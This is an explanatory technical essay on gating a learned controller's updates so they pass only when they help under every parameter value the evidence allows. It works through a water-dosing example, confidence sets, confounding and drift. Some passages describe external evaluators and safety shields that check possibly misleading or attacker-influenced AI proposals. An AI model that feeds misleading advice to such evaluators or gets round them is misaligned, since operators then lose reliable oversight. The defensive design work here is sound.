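# Accepting a learned controller's update only when it helps under every parameter value the evidence allows

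## The acceptance rule and what it guarantees

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into settings for it, such as how far to open a valve, how much of a chemical to add, or how hard to run a boiler. Engineers still often write these rules by hand, but a learned controller is one that a computer has fitted to data. The fitting can continue while the system runs, so a learned controller can also propose changes to current practice. Some of these changes are improvements, but others only look like improvements because the data were few or noisy, and it is usually hard to tell which are which before trying them.

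One approach is to let the learned controller propose updates and have a separate evaluator decide whether to accept them. The evaluator compares each proposal with current practice and accepts it only if it does better under every condition that the evidence has not ruled out. Otherwise, current practice continues. Özgüler (2026), in *Securing quantum error correction against misleading advice from AI agents*, applies this arrangement to quantum computers, where an AI system proposes changes to the operation that repairs errors and an evaluator outside its control decides whether they take effect. The same logic applies to simpler machines, where it is easier to follow.

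### A dosing plant

Suppose a waterworks clears river water by adding a coagulant, which makes fine particles clump together and sink. The plant already has a rule for setting the dose. This rule is the incumbent, meaning the action or controller now in use, which stays in use if the evaluator refuses a proposal. A learned controller, fitted to the plant's records, proposes to change the dose by an amount a. The parameter θ is how much clearer the water becomes for each extra unit of coagulant, which depends on the river's chemistry. Nobody observes θ directly, so the operators can only estimate it from trials in which they vary the dose and record the effect on the water.

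Changing the dose also has a cost, because the filters and the sludge handling downstream are tuned to the present level. Suppose that this cost grows with the square of the change. In suitable units the benefit of the proposal is then

Δ(a, θ) = θa − a²/2.

The benefit is the proposal's performance minus the incumbent's at the same value of θ. Leaving the dose unchanged (a = 0) has zero benefit at every value of θ.

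In the trials, the operators estimate θ at 1.0, with a standard error of 0.2 (the typical size of the estimation error). The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.608 to 1.392. This interval is the confidence set, the parameter values that the data do not rule out. The method used to compute it captures the true value with a stated probability, called the coverage. A coverage of 95% means that if the operators repeated the trials many times and computed a new interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true θ.

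### The rule

The worst-case benefit of a proposal is the smallest value that Δ(a, θ) takes as θ ranges over the confidence set. The gate is the rule that acts on this number. Writing C for the confidence set, it is:

accept a if the minimum of Δ(a, θ) over θ in C is greater than zero; otherwise keep the incumbent.

A proposal that passes is uniformly beneficial, meaning that it has positive benefit at every parameter value in the set.

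An increase of a = 1 has a benefit of θ − 0.5, which is 0.5 at the estimate and 0.892 at the top of the interval. The worst case is at the bottom, where θ is 0.608 and the benefit is 0.108. This is still positive, so the gate accepts the increase. A larger increase, a = 1.5, has a benefit of 0.375 at the estimate but −0.213 at the bottom of the interval, so the gate rejects it and the dose stays the same. With these data, the gate accepts any increase smaller than 1.216, which is twice the lower end of the interval.

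A gate may require a minimum improvement rather than accept any improvement above zero. Özgüler's evaluator accepts a change only if the bound shows an improvement of at least 0.001 in the chosen measure of error. The dosing plant would still accept a = 1 with a margin of 0.1, but not with 0.15. Designers can also set the margin below zero. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), an edited version of a software agent replaces the old one when a lower confidence bound on the difference in their rewards exceeds a small negative tolerance. A slightly worse version can therefore pass, so this guarantee is weaker than the one discussed here.

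### Why an accepted change helps

The proof takes three lines.

1. Suppose that the confidence set C contains the true value of θ.
2. If the gate accepts a, then the true benefit Δ(a, θ) is at least as large as the smallest benefit over C, and the smallest benefit over C is positive. So a helps.
3. The gate can therefore accept a harmful action only when C misses the true θ, and the probability of a miss is at most one minus the coverage.

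With 95% coverage, the probability of accepting a harmful change is at most 5%. In the dosing example it is lower, because the rule can accept a harmful dose increase only if the interval lies entirely above the true value, which happens in 2.5% of trials. An interval that lies entirely below the true value can at worst make the rule reject a helpful increase.

The three lines don't refer to the learned controller. The bound is the same whether the controller is accurate, badly fitted or influenced by an attacker, because line 2 holds for every action at once. Özgüler states explicitly that the controller's accuracy is not among the assumptions. With a poor controller, the plant misses improvements that a better one would have found.

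The 5% limits the probability, calculated before the data are collected, that the gate will accept a harmful change. It does not mean that 95% of accepted changes are good. Suppose the true θ is 0.4, so that a = 1 loses 0.1. The gate accepts a = 1 only when the estimate exceeds 0.892, which happens in about 0.7% of trials when θ is 0.4. In a thousand such plants, about seven would adopt the change, and all seven would be worse off. The guarantee still holds because the gate accepts the harmful change in fewer than 5% of trials.

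Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, bound the expected harm from failures in a closely related case, where the alternative to a recommendation is a safe default with a known loss. They scale all losses to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the default has a loss of 0.4, and the decision-maker adopts a recommendation only when its 95% upper bound on loss is no higher than that. The expected loss is then at most 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.43. The excess over the default's loss is the failure probability times the largest possible harm. The same reasoning applies to the gate, so a 5% failure rate offers little protection when the largest possible harm is enormous.

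### One rule under several names

This short argument has appeared in several fields. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from rewards, it belongs to the study of safe policy improvement. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) start from an estimated model of a system and a bound on its error. They look for the policy with the largest ζ ≥ 0 such that its return is at least the baseline's plus ζ under every model within the error bound. They call this worst-case comparison robust baseline regret. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines improvement over a baseline across all models in an admissible set, but it allows some slack, so the new policy may not be an improvement.

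*Safe Output Feedback Improvement with Baselines* (Zhang, Mattsson and Zachariah, 2024) presents the same idea in control engineering under the name safe controller improvement. The method chooses the controller that minimizes the largest excess cost over a baseline controller across all systems consistent with the data. The baseline has zero excess cost against itself, so the chosen controller's largest excess cost cannot be positive. If the true system is in the set, the chosen controller is therefore at least as good as the baseline. This result and that of Petrik and colleagues both allow a tie, whereas the gate allows a change only if there is a strict gain.

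Researchers in statistics and economics emphasize the guarantee that accompanies a decision. Andrews and Chen attach to each recommended action a certificate, an upper bound on its loss that holds with a stated probability. They prove that the worst-case loss over a confidence set is always such a certificate. Conversely, they prove that for any other method of producing certified decisions, some confidence set yields a decision with a bound at least as tight (up to an arbitrarily small allowance where no exact minimum exists). The designer of a gate can therefore start from a confidence set without ruling out anything better, but the result does not settle which confidence set to use. Economists also have a theory of status-quo preferences, in which a person leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under every belief they take seriously.

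The rule has no agreed inventor. Andrews and Chen see the practice of acting on a confidence set as implicit in the writings of Jerzy Neyman, who developed confidence intervals. Özgüler states the rule for a new setting, an AI controller with a separate evaluator, and describes the guarantee as "a standard confidence-set argument".

### What the proof assumes

The proof uses three assumptions, and the dosing plant can break any of them.

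The guarantee depends first on coverage. If the trials were noisier than the operators believed, and the standard error was really 0.4, then an interval that extends 0.392 either side of the estimate captures the true θ in only about 67% of trials. The ceiling on harmful acceptances rises from 5% to 33%, and the gate's calculations don't show the increase. A correct interval would have run from 0.216 to 1.784. The worst-case benefit of a = 1 on that interval is −0.284, so the gate would have rejected it.

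The benefit formula must also be right. Suppose the penalty for changing the dose is a², twice what the operators assumed. Then a = 1 has a true benefit of θ − 1, which is zero at the estimate and −0.392 at the bottom of the interval, yet the gate has accepted it with an apparent margin of 0.108. More trials of the same kind would narrow the interval for θ but would not reveal or correct this error.

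Finally, the parameter has to stay in the set for as long as the change is in force. If heavy rain after the trials lowers θ to 0.45, the accepted change loses 0.05, even though the interval was valid for the river during the trials. Özgüler shows the same failure in simulation. When the noise in the quantum device abruptly reverses after calibration, violating the assumed limit on its rate of change, the evaluator accepts harmful updates based on genuine calibration records.

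The guarantee also requires the plant to apply the exact action that the evaluator checked. If the gate approves a = 1 but the pump delivers 1.5, the guarantee does not apply.

### Accepting on the estimated average

The most common alternative is to accept any proposal whose estimated benefit is positive. In the dosing example, this means calculating the benefit at θ = 1.0. Averaging the benefit over the uncertainty about θ would give the same answer, because the benefit is linear in θ. This rule accepts a = 1.5, which has an estimated benefit of 0.375, even though that proposal does harm if θ is below 0.75, which the data do not rule out.

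The gate accepts far fewer harmful changes than the average test, but it also rejects many more good ones. When the true θ is 0.4 and a = 1 is harmful, the average test accepts it in about 31% of trials and the gate in 0.7%. When the true θ is 0.8 and a = 1 would bring a gain of 0.3, the average test accepts it in about 93% of trials and the gate in only 32%.

Whether this is a good trade depends on what one counts as a loss, as an example from Andrews and Chen shows. An analyst has a normally distributed estimate of a treatment's effect and must decide whether to treat a whole population. To get the best guaranteed outcome at 95% confidence, the analyst should treat only when the estimate exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which is a gate with a one-sided interval. If the analyst instead wants to limit regret, the shortfall from whichever choice would have been better, then minimizing the worst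 case over an ordinary two-sided interval means treating whenever the estimate is above zero. Under the regret criterion, a missed gain is the same kind of loss as an inflicted harm, whereas the gate treats only the harm as a loss, so someone who thinks the two should weigh equally has a reason to reject it.

The average test offers little protection from harm. Petrik and colleagues note that the optimal policy for the estimated model is not guaranteed to perform as well as the baseline in the real system. The missed gains seem to shrink as the amount of data grows. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) compares a method that takes the policy with the highest estimated value to one that adopts a policy only when it is certifiably better than a baseline. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the certifying method kept its rate of mistaken adoptions at or below 5%. The highest-estimate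 method did better overall with 500 observations or fewer, but the certifying method found improvements more often with 1,000 or more. The data are synthetic, so the crossover point may differ in other problems.

### Demanding good performance in the worst case

A different test ignores the incumbent and accepts a proposal only if it performs well enough in absolute terms under every parameter value. This test can reject an improvement when poor river conditions lower the scores of both doses. Suppose the present dose scores 4θ − 3 and the plant requires a score of at least zero. At θ = 0.608, the present dose scores −0.568. The proposal a = 1 scores 0.108 higher, at −0.460, so the absolute test rejects it. The plant then keeps a dose that is worse than the proposal at every value in the interval.

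Zhang and colleagues demonstrate a related effect with a proportional controller, which has a single setting, the gain, that fixes how strongly it reacts to an error. The best gain for their simulated system was 0.5. With only 200 noisy measurements, the design with the best absolute worst case had a gain close to zero, so it hardly controlled the system. They also measured performance against a baseline controller instead. When the baseline's gain was too high or too low, this method either kept that gain or improved on it. When the baseline's gain was already 0.5, the method moved away from the optimum. This could happen because the computation checked 1,523 sampled systems rather than the whole set, so the strict guarantee did not apply.

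The gate only compares a proposal with the incumbent. If the incumbent is dangerous, a proposal can improve on it under every parameter value the evidence allows and still be dangerous. Özgüler notes that limiting absolute risk would require a further criterion alongside the gate.

### Blocking only dangerous actions

Safety filters, also called shields, provide such a criterion. A filter sits between a controller and the system and blocks actions that could lead to a dangerous state. It may use the evidence much as the gate does. In *SafeCommit* (2026), which concerns software agents that act on remembered information, an action is eligible only if it is safe in every case the evidence allows. The agent may then choose among the eligible actions by expected reward. If there are none, it can gather more information, defer or fall back on a conservative action.

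The gate tests whether an update helps, whereas the shield in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) comes with a bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The bound is computed from logged data and covers every controller behind the shield, so operators can replace one model with another without recomputing it. It also holds for a replacement that does the job worse. At the waterworks, a filter might enforce a legal limit on the coagulant left in the water. A proposal to raise the dose by 1.3 could stay well within that limit and pass the filter, but the gate would refuse it because, at the bottom of the interval, it leaves the plant 0.055 worse off than doing nothing.

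## Building the set of parameter values the evidence allows

The gate's guarantee depends on the confidence set, so the designer first has to decide which quantities are unknown and what to assume about them where there are no data.

### Listing what is unobserved

At the waterworks, θ was the only unknown, but a real plant would have several. The penalty for changing the dose was assumed to be a²/2. If the operators also have to estimate its coefficient c, the benefit is θa − ca²/2 and the parameter is the pair (θ, c). The size of the random disturbances in the trials is also unknown, and most methods of building a set need a value for it. In *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty*, Ho, Le and colleagues include the largest possible disturbance in the parameter, along with the numbers that describe how the system moves.

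With old records, it is also unknown why the operators chose each dose. Someone may have raised it whenever the river smelled of algae, without writing down the reason. The parameters may also change after the trials end, in which case the set needs an extra allowance for drift. Both belong on the list of unknowns, because leaving a quantity off treats it as known exactly.

### Uncertainty that more data would not remove

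Some of the uncertainty comes from having little data. Four times as many dosing trials would halve the width of the interval for θ. The rest would remain no matter how much data of the same kind the operators collected. The identified set is the set of θ values that would still be possible with unlimited data of this kind. If P is the true distribution of the data and P_θ is the distribution that θ implies, the identified set contains every θ for which P_θ = P.

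Feedback control offers a simple example. Let x(t) be the deviation of some measurement from its target and u(t) the controller's adjustment, with

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + noise.

Here a is the share of the deviation that carries over to the next step, and b is the effect of one unit of adjustment. The incumbent sets u = Kx, where K is a fixed number called the gain. Substituting gives x(t+1) = (a + bK) x(t) + noise. Since a and b appear only in the sum a + bK, the data can determine only that sum. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026) use this system in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* to show how a controller can run indefinitely without producing the data needed to tell a and b apart.

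Suppose K = −0.5 and years of records show that a + bK is almost exactly 0.5. Every pair (a, b) with a = 0.5 + 0.5b fits those records equally well. Suppose the engineers also know from the machinery that b lies between 0.5 and 2.5. The identified set is then the line segment from a = 0.75, b = 0.5 to a = 1.75, b = 2.5.

A learned controller proposes the stronger gain K = −1, which changes the coefficient on x(t) from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.5b. We measure performance by the long-run variance of x, which is 1/(1 − c²) when the coefficient is c and the noise has variance 1. The incumbent's variance is 1.33. At b = 0.5 the proposal lowers it to 1.07, but at b = 2.5 it overcorrects and raises it to 2.29, so the gate rejects the proposal. Another decade of records under K = −0.5 would not change this decision.

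A smaller step to K = −0.8 passes. Its variance is 1.14 at b = 0.5 and 1.07 at b = 2.5, and it never exceeds 1.14 in between. The step passes only because b is known to be positive. If b could also be negative, every change of gain would increase the variance somewhere on the line.

The set can stay wide in some directions without affecting the gate's decision. If adjustments carry no penalty, the best gain in this system is −a/b, which makes a + bK zero. Vignola and colleagues point out that all the pairs (a, b) that are indistinguishable under that gain have the same ratio a/b, and so the same best gain. *Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) works through a system with two state variables and two changes to it that are both invisible under the current controller. One changes the input's effect on the second variable, with a matching change in the dynamics, and leaves the best gain where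 it was. The other does the same for the first variable and moves the best gain by about 0.15 per unit of change.

*Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider, 2026) describes how far experiments can narrow the set for linear systems in general, assuming exact measurements. One run with a sufficiently varied input narrows it as far as any number of runs from the same starting state could. The remaining systems all behave the same way in the region the run could reach, but can differ arbitrarily outside it. Only runs from other starting states can narrow the set further.

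### Intervals and ellipsoids

For several parameters, the counterpart of the dosing plant's interval is an ellipsoid:

C = {θ : (θ − θ̂)ᵀ V⁻¹ (θ − θ̂) ≤ q}.

Here θ̂ is the vector of estimates and V is the covariance matrix of their errors. The number q comes from the chi-squared distribution and depends on the number of parameters. At 95% coverage, q is 3.84 for one parameter and 5.99 for two. The one-parameter value gives the usual interval, because 1.96² = 3.84.

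The shape of the set can determine whether the gate accepts a change. Suppose the operators estimate both θ and the penalty coefficient c at 1.0, each with a standard error of 0.2, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, so trials that overstate the response usually overstate the penalty too. The benefit of a = 1 is θ − c/2, and its smallest value over the 95% confidence ellipse is 0.17. The operators could instead form a box from separate 97.5% intervals for each parameter, which also gives the pair at least 95% coverage. The smallest benefit over the box is −0.17, where the lowest θ meets the highest c, a combination that the correlation makes very unlikely. The gate therefore accepts the change with the ellipse and rejects it with the box, although the data are the same.

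With a single parameter, a one-sided interval is enough if the controller can only propose dose increases, because only the lower end matters. Setting the lower limit 1.645 standard errors below the estimate and leaving the upper end open still gives 95% coverage, and it raises the lower limit from 0.608 in the two-sided interval to 0.671. Andrews and Chen prove that the best one-sided bound on θ yields the best guarantee on the decision, provided that a higher θ never makes any available action worse. This condition fails once the controller may also propose decreases, because a higher θ makes a decrease more harmful.

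The interval then has to be two-sided. Suppose the true θ is zero, so that any change of dose does harm. If the designer looks at the estimate before choosing which side to bound, the gate allows some increase whenever the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, and some decrease whenever it is that far below. Each happens in 5% of trials, so the gate allows a harmful change in 10%. With 1.96 standard errors on both sides, each happens in 2.5% of trials, which gives the intended total of 5%.

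### Keeping every value that fits within a noise bound

Set membership needs no probability distribution for the noise, only a limit on its size. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) traces the method to work by Fogel in 1979. If trial t changes the dose by z and produces an effect y, and the noise is never larger than h, the set is

C = {θ : |y(t) − θz(t)| ≤ h for every trial t}.

The table shows three invented trials in a plant whose true θ is 1.0.

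| Change in dose | Measured effect | θ allowed if h = 0.3 | θ allowed if h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| −1 | −0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.8 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| All three | | 0.9 to 1.1 | none |

With h = 0.3, the set runs from 0.9 to 1.1. Each new trial either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged, and the set always contains the true value if the noise bound is right. With several parameters, each measurement adds linear inequalities, so the set is a polytope (a region with flat faces). *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (2020) updates this polytope while the system runs.

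Repeating the same trial may not shrink the set much. *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification* (2026) shows that the radius of the set is at most √T·h/σ, where T is the number of measurements and σ measures how strongly the inputs excited the system. For a single parameter, σ is the square root of the sum of the squared dose changes. Repeating a trial with the same dose change increases √T and σ in proportion, so the bound stays the same, whereas doubling the dose changes halves it. Repetition doesn't lower the bound because noise with no assumed distribution could be proportional to the dose change in every trial, which would look exactly like a different θ. If the noise is random and often comes close to its limit, repeated trials do shrink the set to the true value.

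Many kinds of noise have no strict limit. Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bounded Noise*, instead bound the noise's average square over all N trials, which holds with a chosen probability even when single disturbances can be arbitrarily large. For one parameter their set reduces to

(θ − θ̂)² · m ≤ ε² − r,

where θ̂ is the least-squares estimate, m is the average squared dose change and r is the average squared residual (the part of each measurement that the fit leaves unexplained). The number ε² is the largest plausible average squared noise, and it approaches the assumed noise variance as N grows.

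This set is wider than the usual 95% interval. With 100 trials of unit size and normal noise of variance 1, the usual interval extends 0.20 either side of the estimate, while this set extends about 0.94, using the constants that Brändle and colleagues quote for normal noise. The width they guarantee also shrinks more slowly, so halving it takes sixteen times as many trials instead of four. But methods for designing robust controllers can use the set directly, and it shows when the assumed noise level is too low.

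### Calibrating on past cases

Suppose a water company runs many plants and has already measured θ at most of them. For a new plant, it can predict θ from the river's chemistry and use conformal prediction to decide how wide the set around that prediction should be. The company fits the predictor on some of the measured plants and computes the size of the prediction error at each of the n others, called the calibration plants. It sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes q to be the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where 1 − α is the desired coverage. The set for the new plant is every θ within q of its predicted value. With 39 calibration plants and 95% coverage (α = 0.05), q is the 38th smallest error. At this coverage, the method needs at least 19 calibration plants to give a finite q.

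*Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems* (Patel, Rayan and Tewari, 2024) applies this to engineering designs, where the parameter is a pair of matrices that describe how a design responds to control. The set is a ball around the predicted matrices, and the paper considers only controllers that stabilize every system in that ball.

The method doesn't require a model of the noise, but the new case must be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that nothing distinguishes it from them in advance. A company that calibrates on lowland rivers has no guarantee for a mountain stream. The coverage is also an average over plants. It could be 99% for ordinary rivers and 60% for unusual ones, and most of the gate's mistakes would then be on unusual rivers. The calibration values are also inexact. Patel and colleagues observe only least-squares estimates of a design's true matrices, so they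 need a further argument to extend coverage from the estimates to the true matrices.

### Bounding a hidden cause

None of these constructions accounts for the operator who smelled algae. Raising the dose looks less useful in the records than it is if operators raised it on days that were going to be difficult anyway, and more useful than it is if they raised it on easy days. Statisticians call the unrecorded cause a confounder. More records of the same kind do not remove the bias, so the designer has to assume a limit on how strongly the confounder can act.

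Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, build such a limit into a comparison with current practice. They start from the probability p that a case with given recorded features received a treatment, which the data reveal. The true probability p* may also depend on the outcome the treatment would produce, through causes that nobody recorded. The marginal sensitivity model, which they take from earlier work by Tan, limits the ratio of the odds:

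1/Γ ≤ [p*/(1 − p*)] / [p/(1 − p)] ≤ Γ.

At Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding, and larger values allow more. To estimate how a new policy would perform, the method weights each recorded case by one over its treatment probability p*. Since p* is unknown, the weight can lie anywhere between 1 + (1/p − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(1/p − 1). When p = 0.5 and Γ = 1.5, p* can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the weight from 1.67 to 2.5.

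Suppose operators raised the dose on half of the recorded days. The water met its target on 50% of those days and on 30% of the others, so raising the dose appears to improve the success rate by 20 percentage points. The worst case gives the largest weights to the failures on raised-dose days and to the successes on the other days. At Γ = 1.5, the two rates become 40% and 39.1%, so raising the dose still looks slightly better. At Γ = 2, they become 33.3% and 46.2%, and the gate rejects the update. The decision changes at Γ ≈ 1.53, and more records with the same proportions would not change that threshold. The designer can ask the engineers whether an unrecorded cause could plausibly shift the odds of a raised dose by a factor of 1.5.

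Kallus and Zhou search for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, relative to the baseline, over all the allowed weights. As in safe controller improvement, this smallest worst-case loss cannot be positive if the baseline is among the candidates. They prove that, with a stated probability, the policy's true loss relative to the baseline exceeds the worst-case estimate by at most an error term that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of records. The proof requires the true weights to lie within the limits, and whether they do depends on Γ.

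Kallus and Zhou tested the method on hormone replacement therapy. Observational data from the Women's Health Initiative suggested that the therapy cut coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but researchers had to stop the treatment arm of the parallel randomized trial early because heart disease was rising. Kallus and Zhou learned treatment policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an artificial bonus for treatment, and they varied the bonus.

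With a moderate bonus, the policies that ignored confounding did worse than treating nobody, while the robust policy did better for some values of Γ. With a small bonus, the robust policy avoided harm but made no improvement. With a large bonus, the robust policy treated too few women and did worse than the ordinary methods. These results show that caution can prevent harm but can also miss benefits. Because the bonus was artificial, they are not evidence about the therapy itself.

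To choose Γ, Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much the odds of treatment change. The odds ratios stayed between about 0.8 and 1.2, except when the omitted variable was a strong predictor such as age. A policy trained with Γ = 1.14 limited its worst-case loss for confounding up to 1.2, but one trained with Γ = 1.05 could do substantial harm at that level. The benchmark assumes that unrecorded causes are no stronger than recorded ones, which cannot be confirmed from the records. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), which derives exact worst-case bounds for the same model, lists the choice of Γ as unresolved.

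Letting every record's true weight differ from its apparent weight by as much as Γ allows may be too pessimistic if only a few cases are unusual. Kallus and Zhou offer a second version that also caps the average distance between the two weights.

### From a set to a guaranteed decision

Andrews and Chen's recipe for a certified decision works with any of these sets. For a loss L(a, θ), choose the action δ whose largest loss over the set C is smallest, which gives the tightest bound R:

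R = max over θ in C of L(δ, θ).

At the waterworks, where the loss is minus the benefit, the worst-case benefit of an increase a is 0.608a − a²/2. Its maximum is 0.185, at a = 0.608. The analyst would recommend that increase and certify a gain of at least 0.185 with 95% confidence. The gate requires only that the worst-case benefit be positive.

Their proof that every certified decision can come from a confidence set starts with the decision and constructs the set from it. Given any method that recommends an action with a bound on its loss that holds 95% of the time, they collect every θ at which the action's loss is within the bound. This set contains the true θ 95% of the time, so it is a 95% confidence set. Choosing the action with the best worst-case loss over this set gives a bound at least as tight as the original.

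When the data identify a set of values for θ rather than a single value, the designer has to decide whether the confidence set should cover the true θ or the whole identified set. Suppose the identified set is an interval whose ends the operators estimate at 0.8 and 1.4, each with a standard error of 0.1. Extending each end by 1.645 standard errors, to 0.636 and 1.564, is enough to cover the true θ with 95% probability, because if θ is near the lower end, only an error at that end can exclude it. Covering the whole identified set with the same probability takes a wider interval, since it must include both true ends at once. Extending each end by 1.96 standard errors, to 0.604 and 1.596, is enough.

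Andrews and Chen conclude that covering θ is enough as long as the loss depends on θ itself. The gate meets this condition because the plant operates only at the true value of θ. A designer who instead defines the loss as the worst outcome over the identified set has to cover that whole set.

The shorter interval is less reliable when the identified set is very narrow, because an error in either direction can then exclude θ, and the chance of a miss rises towards 10%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes corrections. Methods designed for a single identifiable value can also fail when the data do not determine the parameter. In simulations reported in *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* (2016), ordinary percentile intervals covered the identified set too rarely in that case, although they had the right coverage when the data did determine the parameter.

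### When the truth is outside the set

A noise bound that is too small is the easiest to detect because it can leave the set empty. In the table above, no value of θ fits all three trials when h = 0.1. Brändle and colleagues prove that their set eventually becomes empty if the true noise is larger than they assumed, because the average squared residual r then exceeds ε². If the noise is smaller than assumed, the set remains valid but may never shrink to a point.

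The set may become empty only after the gate has accepted a harmful update. After the trial at z = 1 alone, the bound h = 0.1 gives a set from 1.1 to 1.3, which is not empty but excludes the true value of 1.0. A gate using that set would accept an increase of 2.1 because the worst-case benefit appears to be 0.105, although the actual benefit would be −0.105.

The gate also needs an explicit rule for an empty set, which means that its assumptions have failed. By the usual convention, the minimum over an empty set is plus infinity, and Andrews and Chen adopt the equivalent convention for losses. A gate that followed this convention would therefore accept every proposal. It should instead reject them all and report the contradiction.

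Statistical intervals usually don't become empty when the model is wrong, since an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is never empty. Economists have designed some intervals specifically to avoid emptiness, including the one in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020). When the model is wrong, that interval still has a coverage guarantee, but for a substitute called the pseudo-true identified set. A gate that relies on such an interval therefore needs a separate test of the model.

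A wrong model class can go unnoticed. Suppose the effect of coagulant tails off, so that a change z clears the water by 1.2z − 0.4z², but the operators assume θz. If every trial uses z = 0.5, the average effect is 0.5 and a straight line with θ = 1.0 fits perfectly. More trials shrink the interval around 1.0, and the gate accepts a = 1.5 with a calculated worst-case benefit close to 0.375, although the true benefit is −0.225. Trials at z = −0.5 would have exposed the error, because they imply a θ of 1.4. Even then, the discrepancy could pass as noise if the assumed noise bound were large enough.

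The candidates may also not include the true explanation. Ho and colleagues assume that their initial set contains the true system, as the engineers did when they put b between 0.5 and 2.5. If b is actually 4, the gain of −0.8 that passed the gate raises the variance from 1.33 to 1.96. The earlier records could not have shown that the assumed range was wrong, because every b on the line fits them equally well and the set never becomes empty. A list of distinct explanations, such as the possible states of the world that an AI agent considers, can become empty if the data contradict them all. However, a method that only ranks the explanations against each other will always put one of them first.

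A Γ that is too small also cannot be detected from the records, because they do not determine the true treatment probabilities. In the hormone therapy case, it took a randomized trial to expose the confounding. When a conformal set no longer suits the new cases, their parameters fall outside it more than 5% of the time, but the company can discover this only by measuring θ at the new plants.

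## Allowing for change after the data were collected

The confidence set describes θ during the trials, but an accepted change runs afterwards, when θ may have left the set.

This could happen in four ways at the waterworks. θ may move gradually as the river warms in spring. It may jump when a reservoir upstream switches to a different outlet. The plant may start receiving more storm runoff, which changes the mixture of water but not how each kind responds to coagulant. Or the new dose may itself alter θ, because extra coagulant makes the water more acidic. Some changes come and go, and *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) simulates this pattern alongside sudden and gradual drift.

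### Adding a drift allowance

Gradual change is the easiest to handle. Suppose the operators assume that θ moves by at most ν per day. If the evidence is t days old, today's θ lies within νt of its value during the trials, so the interval must extend νt further on each side. This extra width is the drift allowance. Whenever the original interval contained θ during the trials, the wider one contains θ today, so the coverage is still at least 95% if the assumption about ν is true.

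If θ may have moved by up to 0.2 since the trials, the lower end of the interval falls from 0.608 to 0.408. The worst-case benefit of a = 1 is then 0.408 − 0.5 = −0.092, so the gate rejects that increase. A smaller increase of a = 0.4 still passes, with a worst-case benefit of about 0.083.

The allowance also makes each certificate expire. An increase of a stays certified until the evidence is (0.608 − a/2)/ν days old. If ν is 0.05 per day, an increase of 1 loses its certificate after about 2.2 days and an increase of 0.4 after about 8.2 days. After about 12.2 days the lower end of the interval reaches zero, and the gate can't certify any increase. It can't certify a decrease either, because the interval still contains positive values of θ.

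A certificate expires when the evidence has become too old to rule out a loss, but the change may still help. If θ has stayed at 1.0, for example, the increase of a = 1 still brings a gain of 0.5.

The allowance also has to cover the time until the next review. Suppose the trials are one day old and the new dose will run for a week before it is reviewed. The evidence will be eight days old by then, so the allowance must be 0.4, and the gate can accept only increases below 0.416. If the gate used only the evidence's current age, it would accept a = 1 with a worst-case benefit of 0.058, and the certificate would expire little more than a day later.

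### Why old data can hurt

Operators who run a trial every day have both old and recent evidence. *PROSE* (Anagnostopoulos, 2026), a purely theoretical paper, derives a bound for this situation. It considers mobile devices that train models and exchange them when they come into range. Each device sends short tests to its neighbours to judge whose model is worth having. The neighbours keep training, so their old scores become less informative.

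The average of n past scores estimates the average of the neighbour's past quality, not its present quality. If quality moves by at most ν per unit of time, each past value lies within ν times its age of the present value. Averaging over the scores gives an interval for present quality that extends

r + νā

on either side of the estimate, where r is the allowance for sampling error and ā is the average age of the scores. The first term shrinks as 1/√n. The second grows as the scores age, and if their average age keeps rising, it eventually outweighs any gain from having more of them. Anagnostopoulos concludes that a device has to discard scores beyond some age. A device then accepts a neighbour only if its lower bound, adjusted for the chance of losing the connection, exceeds the upper bound of every rival and the value of making no exchange.

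The dosing plant shows how quickly old data can become a burden. Suppose the operators run one trial a day, each with a standard error of 0.4, and average the most recent n trials. With ν = 0.05 per day, the interval extends these distances either side of the estimate:

| Days of trials used | Sampling error | Drift allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.784 | 0 | 0.784 |
| 6 | 0.320 | 0.125 | 0.445 |
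| 15 | 0.202 | 0.350 | 0.552 |
| 30 | 0.143 | 0.725 | 0.868 |

A six-day window gives the narrowest interval. With an estimate of 1.0, its lower end is 0.555 and the gate accepts a = 1. A thirty-day window gives a wider interval than today's trial alone, and the gate refuses. The operators can choose the six-day window in advance because the widths don't depend on the results. They shouldn't try several windows and keep the one that gets the proposal accepted.

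*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) describes the same trade-off for learning in general. If the drift is at most Δ per observation, the best number of recent observations to use scales as Δ^(−2/3) and the resulting error as Δ^(1/3). If the river drifted one-eighth as fast, the best window would be about four times as long and the interval about half as wide.

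### Sudden changes and different cases

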